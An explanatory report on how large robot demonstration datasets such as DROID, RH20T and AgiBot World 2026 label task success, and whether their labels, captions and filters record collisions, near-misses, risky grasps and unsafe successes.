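# Do robot demonstration datasets record near-misses and unsafe successes?

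## What is a robot demonstration, and what is written down about it?

A robot demonstration is a recorded example of a task, such as folding a towel or loading a dish rack, from which a robot later learns to do the task by itself. Usually a person steers the robot through the task while a computer stores the camera images and the arm's movements. One large collection, released with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), contains 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours.

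The recordings come with written labels, which typically state the robot's task and often whether it succeeded. But a robot can complete its task and still break something along the way, or come within a few millimetres of doing so. The question is whether the labels record collisions, near-collisions, risky grasps and people close to the arm. If they don't, it also matters how many recordings marked as successes contain such events, and whether robots trained on those recordings learn the same behaviour.

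### Recording an episode

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. Operators record most episodes by teleoperation, steering the robot continuously while it works. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. The most direct is to guide the arm by hand. With a leader arm, the operator moves a second arm and the robot copies it, often joint by joint. Virtual-reality controllers and joysticks work with many kinds of robot, but software has to translate the hand's motion into joint commands, which reduces precision. Many rigs don't feed forces back to the operator's hand, and Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, gives this as one reason teleoperation is clumsy. Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of teleoperation data turns out to be useful for training. An operator who cannot feel contact may also brush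 against something without noticing.

A recording session can be quite informal. *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, a tutorial for Hugging Face's open-source robot learning toolkit LeRobot, describes one. The operator types a command that names the robot, the leader arm, the cameras and the task ("Grab the black cube"). Each episode lasts 60 seconds by default, with another 60 seconds to reset the scene, and the tutorial suggests recording at least 50 episodes. The right arrow key ends an episode early, and the left arrow key cancels it and starts it again.

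An operator who fumbles can press the left arrow key to discard the take, but the tutorial gives no rule for when to do so. Two operators with different standards would therefore produce different datasets, even before anyone labels the episodes. In simulation, software can make the selection. For example, LeIsaac's *LeRobot Recorder* uses the task's success status to determine whether to save an episode.

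A recorded demonstration is mostly numbers and video. In the format described in Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, a table holds the robot's state, the commanded action and a timestamp for every frame. Video files hold the camera images, and metadata files give the task sentence and the point where each episode starts and stops. "State" usually means the joint positions plus how far the gripper is open. For the small single arms used in *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026), the state is six numbers, recorded alongside three camera views at 20 frames per second.

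Fewer datasets record force or touch. Of the 44 real-robot datasets that Ye and colleagues tabulate, 16 list force, torque or touch among their signals. *T-Rex* (2026), a dataset for robot hands, records the net force and torque for each of ten fingertips, along with a map of how the sensor's surface deforms.

### What a robot learns from the file

The learned program that controls a robot is called its policy. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning. As Potter explains, the model receives the camera images and the robot's state from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. The training program compares this prediction with what the operator did, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times, using moments from all the demonstrations.

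Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers make a VLA by further training a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text on the web, to output robot actions. A VLA takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's state. It typically returns a sequence of future actions, called a "chunk". The models that Allshire and colleagues trained predict 30 steps at a time and run at 30 steps per second, so each of their chunks covers about a second of movement.

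After training, the policy takes the operator's place. In *LocoPilot* (2026), the VLA sends the same commands through the same interface that the operator used, at the same rate. An episode in which a trained policy controls the robot is called a rollout. Rollouts and demonstrations can look almost identical on disk. In the Hugging Face tutorial, nearly the same command records both, but for a rollout the user also adds the policy's location and starts the dataset's name with "eval".

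Plain behaviour cloning treats the operator's action as the right answer by definition. If the arm clipped a glass, the model is still trained to reproduce the movement that clipped it, and that movement counts as much as any other. Some newer methods also use ratings. Kadam and Parsa mention VLAs that can learn even from failed episodes, because the training data indicates how good each episode or action was. Such methods can account for a clipped glass only if the ratings reflect it.

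### Instructions, success labels and timed labels

An annotation scheme is the set of fields, categories and rules that people or programs use to label episodes. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full scheme for a dataset of 40,543 two-armed demonstrations. One group operated the robots, a separate team wrote the labels without using a vision-language model (VLM), and another team audited a sample. Each episode has a text summary, a record of its outcome and execution quality, and labels for stretches of time within it. In other datasets, different people or programs often produce these different kinds of annotation.

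The instruction, or caption, is a sentence about the task. It generally stays fixed for the whole episode, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In LeRobot, the operator types it in before the robot moves. The *LocoPilot* team generated its instructions from templates, while a commercial VLM wrote those for *T-Rex*. For a long time, the instruction was often almost all that was written down about an episode. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) says that a dataset in the LeRobot format used to hold "exactly one sentence about each episode".

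The success label records whether the episode achieved its task. On real robots, a person often sets it. Selvaraj and colleagues had a single operator grade 3,118 rollouts as successful if the robot achieved the goal cleanly, suboptimal if it got there with a poor-quality finish, and failure otherwise. This scheme doesn't make clear how to grade a rollout with a collision halfway through, since "cleanly" might rule out success, but the suboptimal grade is about the finish. In a simulator, a program can check for success. The check in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ends a rollout once the goal condition has held for ten steps in a row. *ManiGuard* checks safety separately, which is not the norm.

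Timed labels apply to part of an episode. Most of them name subtasks, such as "pick up plate". Choghari and colleagues have 533,913 of these, about 13 per episode, all in free text. In the collection from Allshire and colleagues, 1,552 of the 3,553 hours have them. Writing them by hand is slow, so Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* uses a vision-language model, which receives two frames per second, describes them and then divides the episode into segments. A new segment begins when, for example, the robot picks up or releases an object, or an object reaches a new location. The results are still rough. On a benchmark of 100 episodes, Hugging Face reports a score of 0.197 out of 1 for matching the segments that people had marked, although the descriptions agreed in 61% of the segments that did match. The format has eight styles of annotation, including subtasks, plans, remembered events and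 questions about the image, but none for collisions, drops or damage.

### One cup, five runs

In this invented example, a robot receives the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", and a salt shaker and a glass stand near its path. The table lists five ways the episode could go and the label that an ordinary yes-or-no success test would give each one.

| What happens | Success label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
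| The cup reaches the shelf and the arm stays well clear of everything | Success | Safe success |
| The cup reaches the shelf, but the arm knocks over the salt shaker on the way | Success | Unsafe success |
| The cup reaches the shelf and the arm passes the glass with 4 mm to spare | Success | Safe success, if the only rule is to touch nothing else |
| The arm stops short, still holding the cup | Failure | Safe failure |
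| The arm drops the cup and it breaks | Failure | Unsafe failure |

A clean run, a run that topples a salt shaker and a narrow miss are all marked with the same word. They also have the same instruction, so that doesn't distinguish them either. Timed labels might, because the toppled shaker has moved to a new location and a careful annotator could give that movement its own segment. But if the scheme calls for subtasks, the annotator has no particular reason to do this, and "pick up cup, move to shelf, release cup" would be a correct set of labels even if the shaker fell.

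In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use similar cases to criticise how researchers test VLAs. A policy that sweeps a salt shaker off the counter, or carries a cup at such a tilt that it would spill, still passes a test that only measures whether the goal was reached. They therefore score safety separately from success. Peng and colleagues and *SafeManip* (2026) do the same, and sort every rollout into the four outcomes in the table's last column. Because a robot that never moves would always count as safe even when it fails the task, Peng and colleagues separately count rollouts in which the robot touches no relevant object.

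Whether a narrow miss counts as safe depends on the limit someone has set. Suppose the arm misses a glass by 4 mm. If the rule is "no contact", the run has a safety margin of 4 mm. If the rule is "stay 10 mm away", the margin is minus 6 mm and the same movement is an unsafe success. Existing rules tend to concern contact and its effects. Fan and colleagues, for instance, allow a bystander object to shift by up to 5 mm, so a salt shaker pushed 4 mm passes and one pushed 6 mm fails. None of their eight families of rules measures clearance, so the run that narrowly missed the glass would score the same as a clean run.

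### Raw signals and labels

The video probably shows the salt shaker falling. A force sensor in the wrist, if the robot has one, may have registered a jolt, and a microphone would have picked up the clatter. Someone could recover the event later from these raw signals. A label, by contrast, is an entry that names the event, so that a search can find it and a training program can use it. To produce a label from the signals, a person has to watch the video, a model has to process it, or someone has to write a rule that detects the event from the sensor readings.

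In a simulator this is fairly easy, because the program has the position of every object and every contact between them. Fan and colleagues score safety afterward from recorded rollouts, without changing the tasks. Peng and colleagues built a monitor that checks each trajectory step by step and marks the step at which the trajectory breaks a rule, so these labels are also timed, but they mark harm.

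Unsafe events are harder to identify in real recordings, and the narrow miss is probably the hardest case. The joint positions show where the arm was but not where the glass was, and Selvaraj and colleagues, for example, did not record objects' starting positions. The distance between arm and glass then has to be estimated from video. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 25 mm between frames at 20 frames per second, so the closest moment may well fall between images. Extra sensors help with some events. Ye and colleagues describe a benchmark in which touch sensors in the gripper's fingers make it possible to measure slipping and excessive squeezing even when the task nominally succeeds.

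Processing can also remove signals. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful rollouts at the moment of completion, so if a glass wobbled and fell a second later, the fall would not be in the file. Ye and colleagues ran automatic quality checks over 10,208 hours of robot data and marked 135 hours as invalid, for reasons such as sudden jumps in speed or a mismatch between the commanded and the actual movement. A hard knock might conceivably trip one of these checks. The check would flag it only as a bad frame, and a user who filtered out flagged frames would remove the knock from the training data without learning that it had happened.

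### Evidence about people and evidence about policies

Most published counts of unsafe success come from rollouts of trained policies. Fan and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and *SafeManip* all score such rollouts, largely in simulation, and Fan and colleagues' simulated scenes contain no people. These counts are good evidence of how policies behave but weak evidence of what the demonstrations contain. A policy can drift into positions where no operator ever put the robot, and it can't discard a bad attempt and record it again, as an operator can by pressing the left arrow key. A low rate of unsafe success in rollouts also would not prove that the operators had been careful.

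The release from Selvaraj and colleagues includes both rollouts and demonstrations for the same 12 tasks on the same robots. Of the 3,118 rollouts, 73% are failures, while all 600 demonstrations are labelled "successful" because they are successful "by construction". The operator's three-way grading covered only the rollouts, so a demonstration with a poor finish would have the same label as a tidy one. Peng and colleagues released 8,000 demonstrations, keeping only those that completed the task without breaking a rule. Their set therefore contains no unsafe successes by design, and it doesn't show how common they were before filtering.

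## How do large demonstration datasets decide what counts as success?

The person who steered the robot usually decides whether an episode succeeded. In DROID and RH20T, two widely used collections, operators judged each episode after recording it. Operators on other projects deleted recordings they considered bad, and in simulation a program judges success. Few of these schemes mention safety. Of the datasets below, only RH20T has an outcome label known to refer to collisions, and that label covers only severe ones.

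### Marks and ratings from the operator

For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions recorded demonstrations with the same model of robot arm in 564 scenes, including offices and homes. Before recording, the collector entered all the tasks that the scene allowed, and the software picked one at random for each episode. The collector also marked whether the episode was a success. About 76,000 episodes are marked as successes, and roughly 16,000 as "not successful".

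Khazatsky and colleagues don't define success any further. A collector who put the cup on the shelf but toppled the salt shaker could reasonably have chosen either mark, and 50 collectors probably didn't all choose the same one. The metadata include the collector's ID, so someone could at least check whether some people mark failures far more often than others. The mark also doesn't record why an attempt failed, so "not successful" could mean that the arm missed the cup, dropped it or hit the table.

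The other fields don't supply the missing information. They contain three camera streams, the positions and velocities of the arm and gripper, camera calibration, the building, the type of scene and the instructions. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* documents the version prepared for training, in which every step also has a "reward". For demonstrations, the reward is 1 on the final step, so a collision halfway through wouldn't change it.

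NVIDIA's *DROID* dataset card (2026) describes a later conversion of the dataset to the LeRobot format, with 57,639 episodes in a "success" folder and 14,268 in a "failure" folder. The successes have 53,086 different task IDs, while the failures have 52. Presumably Khazatsky and colleagues did not have crowd workers caption the failures. Sample code in the *droid* repository on Hugging Face, which hosts later annotations, also looks up episodes only in the success folder. The episodes in which something visibly went wrong therefore seem to have the poorest descriptions. They are also shorter, averaging about 17 seconds against 22 for the successes, perhaps because collectors stopped some of them early.

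NVIDIA's version includes the measured motor torque (turning force) in each of the seven joints, which Khazatsky and colleagues don't list among their fields. A hard bump should produce a spike in torque, so someone could search for collisions even among the successes. At 15 readings per second, a brief tap might fall between readings.

In *RH20T*, Fang, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteer operators to rate every episode from 0 to 9. A 0 means "the robot enters the emergency state (e.g., hard collision)", a 1 means the task failed, and scores from 2 to 9 reflect how well the operator thought the task went.

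A score of 0 depends on the robot entering an emergency state. A hard collision is the example given, but other faults might trigger that state too. Fang, Fang and colleagues mention elsewhere that poor teleoperation can make a robot collide with its surroundings with enough force to trigger an emergency stop. A lighter knock wouldn't stop the arm. If the arm toppled a salt shaker and then finished the task, the episode would get a score between 2 and 9. The scale has no written criteria for those scores, so one volunteer might deduct points for the shaker and another might not.

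The number of zeros is also unclear. Fang, Fang and colleagues report about ten successes for every failure among 110,000 recordings, but Khazatsky and colleagues point out that this total counts each camera's view separately, and they estimate about 13,000 distinct episodes. At ten to one, roughly 1,200 of those would be failures, and an unknown share of the failures would be zeros.

RH20T's sensor data is much more detailed than its labels. A sensor at the wrist records force and torque 100 times per second, microphones record sound, and one of the seven robot set-ups has touch sensors in the fingertips. The operators steered with a device that fed forces back to the hand, so they could feel contact that many other operators can't. RH20T is therefore a good dataset to search for bumps in highly rated episodes.

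Repackaged versions of the data may include the rating without its explanation. robot-lev's *rh20t_cfg4*, an unofficial LeRobot version of one set-up with 2,182 episodes, stores the rating beside the force readings. Its dataset card doesn't explain the scale, and neither does the *RH20T* card by Fang, Fang and colleagues. A user could easily mistake a 0, which records an emergency, for a rating of very poor work.

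### Recordings that operators threw away

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a collection in which the operators did judge safety. Their method, DIAL, adds new captions to existing demonstrations. In each demonstration, an operator steered a one-armed mobile robot around an office kitchen, following one of 551 commands such as "pick water bottle". The operators discarded unsafe or failed demonstrations, and the team saved the remaining 80,000 as successes.

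The dataset keeps no record of the operators' safety judgments, because the operators discarded the runs they judged unsafe. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many runs were discarded or what made one unsafe. The remaining 80,000 may well be safer than DROID's successes, since the operators tried to remove the unsafe ones, but we can't tell by how much. The team followed the collection procedure of RT-1, an earlier dataset of about 130,000 demonstrations, so RT-1's operators may have discarded unsafe runs too.

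Eight of the robot's 551 commands are to knock something over, for example "knock redbull can over". A falling can is the goal in those episodes but would be an accident in most others, so a program that searches for toppled objects has to check the instruction before it labels the event harmful.

Other teams set limits on what an episode may contain. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, released 34,500 demonstrations, totaling 720 hours, of a two-armed robot doing tasks such as clearing tables and packing medication. Strict protocols limited how often an operator could fail and retry within an episode, and how long the robot could stay idle. Some failed attempts were therefore acceptable, so a good demonstration could include an operator dropping a pill bottle, picking it up again and packing it.

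### Pooled datasets and recent releases

Open X-Embodiment combines datasets from many laboratories. Ye and colleagues list 2.4 million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. The laboratories collected their data separately, so they probably didn't share a standard for success. Fang, Duan and colleagues find that the component datasets vary widely in quality and in the accuracy of their language annotations. To learn what "success" meant for a given episode, a user has to go back to the dataset it came from.

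One of those components is BridgeData V2, with about 60,100 episodes. According to Khazatsky and colleagues, people steered 85% of them and scripts produced the rest. In their survey, Ye and colleagues list images, robot state, actions and language for this dataset, but no force readings or labels for failure or harm. BridgeData V2 may still have outcome labels, because the survey also omits DROID's success mark and RH20T's rating.

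The survey's table lists failure labels for only two of its 44 datasets, RoboMIND and its successor. RoboMIND has 107,000 episodes covering 479 tasks. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) has 310,000 episodes of two-armed manipulation, including 20,000 from mobile robots, and a spill could matter a great deal in some of its tasks, such as chemistry experiments. Ye and colleagues also list touch and force signals for it. A failure label helps a user find episodes that went wrong, but if it applies only to failed episodes, it won't identify a successful one in which the cup reached the shelf but the salt shaker fell.

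Two large releases from 2026 describe the steps of a task in more detail. For BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), usually written HIW-500, people steered a humanoid robot through housework in real homes in Southeast Asia. The first release covers more than 500 hours of tasks such as restocking a fridge and sweeping the floor. It has more than 148,000 subtask annotations using 161 different labels, but the project page doesn't specify whether people or software applied them. The page lists cameras, joint positions, motion sensors and language, but no field for success or harm. An outcome could be included in "episode info", which the page lists without details.

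The other release is xdof's *ABC-130k*. Judging by its size, it is probably the collection from Allshire and colleagues, or a version of it. Its annotation file contains the task name and the subtask segments. The release also includes a geometric model of the robot station that a physics simulator can use to detect collisions. Someone could replay the recorded joint angles in this model to calculate how close the two arms came to each other or to the fixed parts of the station. The replay would still lack the cup and the salt shaker, because they aren't part of the station.

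Several of these datasets are available in the LeRobot format, which lets publishers decide how to store an outcome. NVIDIA's table of fields for DROID has no success column, so a user has to know which folder an episode came from to tell whether it succeeded. The RH20T conversion has a column for the rating, and a publisher could add one for collisions in the same way. But a program that reads many LeRobot datasets can't count on finding the outcome in the same place, or at all.

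### How a simulator decides

A simulator can replace the operator's judgment with a test on where the objects are. A typical example comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark that Fang, Duan and colleagues use to test MolmoAct2. In one task, a black bowl stands between a plate and a small dish called a ramekin, and the robot has to put the bowl on the plate. The goal consists of one condition:

On(black bowl, plate)

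The condition is true if the bowl touches the plate and sits on it, roughly centred. The program checks this at every step and ends the episode once the condition holds. The ramekin doesn't appear in the condition, so the robot can sweep it off the table and still succeed.

Let s_t be the positions of the robot and all objects at step t, and let T be the last step. The success label, G(s_T), depends only on the last step. It equals 1 if the goal conditions hold and 0 otherwise. To label a collision, the program has to check every step from 1 to T for contact between the robot and anything it shouldn't touch. To label a near-collision, it also needs the distance d(s_t) between the arm and the nearest object to avoid. The episode contains a near-collision if the smallest value of d(s_t) is above zero but below a chosen limit, such as 10 mm.

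A designer could add conditions to the goal, for instance that the ramekin must still be upright in its original place. This would catch damage that lasts until the end, but not a glass that rocks and settles or an arm that scrapes along the table. Detecting those events would require a check at every step, like the monitor that Peng and colleagues built.

### What captions mention and leave out

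People usually write captions as commands, which state what the robot should do, so an accident that the success label misses wouldn't appear in the caption either. For DROID, up to three crowd workers independently wrote an instruction for each episode.

Xiao and colleagues' annotators also had little information, since they saw only the first and last frames of an episode. They described how one might command a robot to get from the first to the last. If the arm hit a bottle and the bottle stayed upright, neither frame would show the collision. If the bottle fell, the last frame would probably show it lying on the counter, but the annotator would have to decide whether the fall was part of the command.

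The annotators captioned 2,800 episodes in this way. For the rest of the 80,000, Xiao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to choose from 18,719 candidate captions based on the same two frames. The candidates came from the annotators and from GPT-3, a language model which the team asked to rephrase the original commands. In one example, the robot puts a green can in a white bowl. CLIP's highest-ranked captions add where the can stood or what the bowl was made of, and some get a detail wrong. A list of commands is unlikely to include a caption saying that the arm hit a cup on the way.

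Newer captioning models are given more of the episode. To make instructions more varied and accurate, Fang, Duan and colleagues gave an open-source VLM a sample of the frames and the original instruction, and prompted it to write a new instruction close to a randomly chosen length. One older dataset, BC-Z, had only 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes, and some hobbyists' recordings had captions like "lerobot_test". The new captions roughly doubled the number of unique instructions across the datasets, from 71,121 to 146,485. A model given frames from the middle of an episode might detect a falling salt shaker, but it was still prompted for an instruction, so its caption would probably not mention the fall.

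Some annotation projects come closer to recording physical events. Ye and colleagues describe RoboInter1.5, which adds frame-by-frame annotations, including grasp poses and contact points, to more than 230,000 existing episodes. If the contact points include accidental contacts, a user could search for frames where the robot touched something other than its target. If they mark only intended contact with the target, they would help a user find risky grasps but not collisions.

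### Which episodes developers keep

Developers still rely heavily on the success mark. To train MolmoAct2, a VLA, Fang, Duan and colleagues selected 74,604 DROID episodes that were marked as successful, had at least one valid instruction and contained no significant pauses. None of these criteria concerns safety. The selection matters a good deal because DROID supplies 30% of the robot examples in the model's first stage of training. Khazatsky and colleagues also left out the "not successful" episodes when they trained their own policies, and found that this worked well.

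Filtering by success probably removes some harmful events. If the arm dropped and broke the cup, the collector presumably marked the episode as a failure, and filtering removed it. The episode with the toppled salt shaker is more likely to stay in the dataset, because the cup still reached the shelf. The harmful events that remain are mostly those that didn't prevent the task from succeeding or that the collector didn't notice.

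The filter for pauses might also remove evidence of accidents. It keeps only stretches of at least one second in which the robot isn't idle. An operator who has just knocked something over may well stop for a moment to look, and the filter could then cut that pause, a useful clue, and keep the movement that caused the accident.

Fang, Duan and colleagues filtered public LeRobot datasets for small hobbyist robots, keeping 38,059 episodes from 1,222 datasets. They removed corrupt files, evaluation datasets and data with unsuitable licences, then scored three episodes from each remaining dataset with an automatic quality measure called TOPReward. A dataset passed if its average score exceeded a threshold based on datasets that people had checked. This is a sensible way to remove poor datasets, but the datasets kept had about 31 episodes each on average, so most episodes were never scored, and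 a collision in one of those wouldn't have affected whether its dataset passed.

### Five events across nine datasets

The table shows whether a user could find five kinds of event in each dataset. "Labelled" means a field records the event. "Recoverable" means the documentation shows no such field, but a recorded signal could reveal the event at least some of the time. "Absent" means the recording itself is gone. The entries for Open X-Embodiment, BridgeData V2 and the two versions of RoboMIND rely mainly on the survey by Ye and colleagues, so the table may miss some of their labels.

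| Dataset | Collision | Near-collision | Risky grasp | Person nearby | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Recoverable (video, motor torque) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video, gripper position) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
| RH20T | Labelled if it causes an emergency state (rating 0), otherwise recoverable (force, sound) | Recoverable (video with depth) | Recoverable (force, some touch) | Recoverable if in view or audible | Labelled (rating 0) |
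| DIAL collection | Absent if discarded, otherwise recoverable (video) | Absent if discarded, otherwise recoverable (video) | Absent if discarded, otherwise recoverable (video) | Recoverable if in view | Absent if discarded, otherwise not found in the documentation |
| Open X-Embodiment | Recoverable (video, some force) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video, some force) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
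| BridgeData V2 | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
| RoboMIND | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | Recoverable (video, force, touch) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (force, touch) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
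| HIW-500 | Recoverable (video, motion sensor) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable (video) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |
| ABC-130K | Recoverable (video, torque) | Recoverable (station model for the arms, video for loose objects) | Recoverable (video, torque) | Recoverable if in view | Not found in the documentation |

Both "labelled" entries are in the RH20T row and come from the same rating. A rating of 0 applies to the whole episode, so a user would still have to search the force readings to find out whether there was an impact and, if so, when.

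Some of these events would be easier to recover from the data than others. A hard collision in RH20T should be fairly easy to find, because the wrist sensor would register it and the microphones might too. A narrow miss would have to be found from the video alone. Ye and colleagues describe DROID-3D, which might help by adding estimated depth and improved camera calibration to more than 70,000 DROID episodes. Estimated depth may be good enough to distinguish a 4 mm gap from a 200 mm one, but probably not from light contact. The cameras may also not capture people near the robot. DROID's recording protocol, for example, was designed partly to keep the operator out of view.

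## What do failure and error labels record inside an episode?

Some datasets also mark the moment when something went wrong. These labels can identify why the robot failed at its task, or they can record harm. A robot that misses a cup when it closes its gripper has made an error but harmed nothing, whereas knocking over a salt shaker is harm even if the cup reaches the shelf. Most failure datasets are designed to explain failures, so their labels fit the missed cup much better than the toppled shaker. A few record drops or damage whether or not the robot finishes its task, so they can be used to find unsafe successes.

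### Labels that explain a failed task

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources to test how well VLMs recognise failure. It separates planning failures from execution failures. In a planning failure, the intended action is already wrong before the robot moves, for example when the robot is about to pick up the wrong cup. In an execution failure, the action doesn't produce the intended result. Both definitions concern only the task, so they don't cover harm along the way.

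Everyday execution failures are often hard to notice. Navasardyan and colleagues mention a peg that stops just short of its hole, a gripper that looks closed but never touched the part, and a part released slightly too early. REASSEMBLE, a dataset of assembly and disassembly, probably contains many failures like these. People steered the robot, and every segment is labeled. The 516 failed segments were not staged, so they are unusually good evidence of what goes wrong under human control. But a failed segment may only mean that a part didn't go in, with no damage, and a part that scraped its way into place could have counted as a success. The recordings include force, torque and sound, so a user could search the successful segments for hard impacts.

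RoboFAC attaches questions and answers to its videos. For one failed attempt to insert a cylinder, the answers record that the robot did not succeed and that the error happened during the subtask "Reach for the cylinder on the table." Developers can use labels like these to train a model that finds the faulty step and suggests a correction. If the arm had bumped a mug and then inserted the cylinder correctly, there would be no faulty step for the model to find.

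### Staged and edited failures

Navasardyan and colleagues sort their sources by how the failures came about, which affects what events a dataset can contain. In RoboFAC and BotFails, a person steered the arm and made mistakes deliberately. In REFLECT, a real arm followed a script that fixed the outcome in advance. Other failures never happened. For one source, researchers perturbed or reversed the trajectories of successful BridgeData V2 demonstrations so that the arm acted on the wrong object or left it in the wrong place. AHA's developers also perturbed demonstrations. Some benchmarks pair a recording of a success with a different instruction, so it is labeled a failure even though the robot did nothing wrong.

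*FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of sensor readings from industrial robots, describes how the team produced each fault. To make the gripper drop a box, they triggered a release command at a scripted point in the movement. They damaged a screw thread with sandpaper, and for an "external arm disturbance" they applied a continuous push or pull to the arm while it moved. In one fault, which is close to a risky grasp, the gripper closes after the arm has begun to lift, so it holds the object off-centre. Few other datasets label a bad grip separately from the drop that might follow.

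Staging makes the labels precise because the team knows what it did and when, but it also limits the dataset to events that someone thought of. A person staging a failure will normally make the task fail, and has little reason to stage a run in which the arm brushes a salt shaker and then succeeds. Dangerous events are probably scarce too, since an operator who drops a cup on purpose is likely to choose one that won't break, and is very unlikely to hit a colleague with the arm.

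Staged failures also don't show how often failures happen. In FailBench, 54% of the attempts are failures because the team aimed for about half. Three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, but six of the eight sources that supplied them contain policy rollouts. Only REASSEMBLE and RH20T supplied natural failures from human teleoperation.

### Why a list of failures misses unsafe successes

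Suppose a team records 1,000 episodes and sorts the 200 failures by cause, but never examines the 800 successes. If the robot knocks something over in 50 of those successes, none of the 50 gets a label, however carefully the team labels the failures. Applying the same categories to the successes later may not help either, because a list of reasons for failure has no obvious place for an accident that didn't cause a failure.

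Datasets avoid this problem if annotators look for errors in every episode. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released ReSTEP, a collection of 3,156 episodes that all end in success. In one task, a robot centres a parcel, flips it to expose the label and pushes it away. In the other, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns it so a camera can scan the code and places it in a basket. Annotators marked the frames that showed an error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

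ReSTEP also separates human demonstrations from episodes that began under a policy's control, which is rare. A labelled mistake appears in 18 of the 1,953 parcel demonstrations (0.9%) and 66 of the 959 bottle demonstrations (7%). Another 244 bottle episodes began with a policy in control and an operator ready to intervene, and 179 of those (73%) contain a labelled mistake. Labelled mistakes were far less common when people steered the robot, though the operators presumably intervened because the policy was struggling.

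These percentages don't measure how often unsafe successes occur, because an empty grasp wastes time but usually harms nothing, and the published totals don't separate empty grasps from drops. Wang and colleagues wanted the labels to train a model that estimates how much of a task is complete. The target value falls during a labelled error and rises again afterwards. Dropping the bottle fits this scheme, since the robot has to pick it up again. A bump against the basket that doesn't set the task back fits less well, and annotators may not have marked one.

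ARMBench, a pick-and-place dataset, comes much closer to recording harm. Its labels identify handling defects, such as a package that opened or came apart. A robot can tear a package open and still deliver it to the right place, so a defect doesn't imply that the task failed. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 139 ARMBench clips as part of a larger benchmark. It recorded severe harm in 48 clips but failure in only 33, so in at least 15 the robot completed the task despite severe harm. This shows that defect labels can identify unsafe successes that a list of failures would miss, but it doesn't give a rate for ARMBench as a whole, because the selected clips may not be typical.

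ARMBench's labels, however, cover only what happened to the package, so they might show no defect when a robot scraped the side of a bin but delivered the package intact. RoboVAD, a benchmark for detecting anomalies in videos of robot arms, includes failed grasps, which mostly explain failures, and drops, which may also be harmful. A user looking for harmful events would have to decide which anomaly types qualify, then check the consequences of each drop.

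### AgiBot World 2026

AgiBot World 2026 is probably the largest attempt so far to label errors inside real-robot episodes. The robot maker AGIBOT is publishing it in stages. For the first release, operators steered robots mainly in commercial and service settings. When they recovered from an error, AGIBOT kept and annotated the episode, which many teams would have deleted.

The second release, from June, contains collisions that people caused while steering the robot. Operators made the robot interact with many materials and mechanisms to explore how objects behave, and AGIBOT (2026) lists missed grasps, collisions, drops, unstable contacts and liquid splashes among the recorded events. This shows that human-steered recordings can contain such events, but collisions are probably much more common here than in ordinary demonstrations because the operators were looking for unusual interactions.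 AGIBOT's announcement doesn't describe a separate label for each event, so a user may have to find the splashes by watching the videos.

The third release, from September, has the most detailed labels. It combines demonstrations, policy rollouts and episodes in which a person corrected the policy, across 14 tasks such as plugging in an Ethernet cable and unlocking a door. AGIBOT (2026) gives these totals for its 11,430 episodes:

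| Label | Number of segments | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask, with completion status | 98,159 | 8.6 |
| Disturbance | 26,493 | 2.3 |
| Human intervention | 10,684 | 0.9 |
| Error state | 5,795 | 0.5 |

The announcement doesn't define "disturbance" or "error state". A disturbance could be a person moving the object while the robot reaches for it, or the robot nudging something by accident, and these would mean very different things for safety. The totals also combine all three types of episode. Of the 2,393 rollouts, 1,369 failed, but the figures don't separate errors in rollouts from errors in demonstrations, so we can't calculate how often people made errors while steering.

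The data format records more detail than the totals. It stores each error as an "Error Frame", an entry that can cover a range of frames and has fields for the cause and for whether the situation was "restorable". Annotators can label a collision, but the format has no fixed list of causes, so two annotators might describe the same collision in different words, and one might mark a light collision that the other would not.

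*MMTA* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine video, text and sensor readings, sorts annotators' error descriptions from part of AgiBot World 2026 into four categories: "paused", "meaningless operation", "fall" and "other". Pauses and redundant movements are inefficient but not normally harmful. "Fall" covers dropped objects. Collisions have no category, so one in which nothing fell would presumably come under "other". The benchmark also leaves out segments with more than one type of anomaly, which would exclude a collision followed by a long pause. Its 1,308 examples are useful for studying drops but of little use for finding collisions.

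The raw labels can identify some unsafe successes. Navasardyan and colleagues report in RoboGrade that an AgiBot World 2026 episode can carry an error label for a drop or a collision even if the robot then finishes the task. A user could select episodes that have both a completed task and such an error, which is an advantage over DROID's single success mark.

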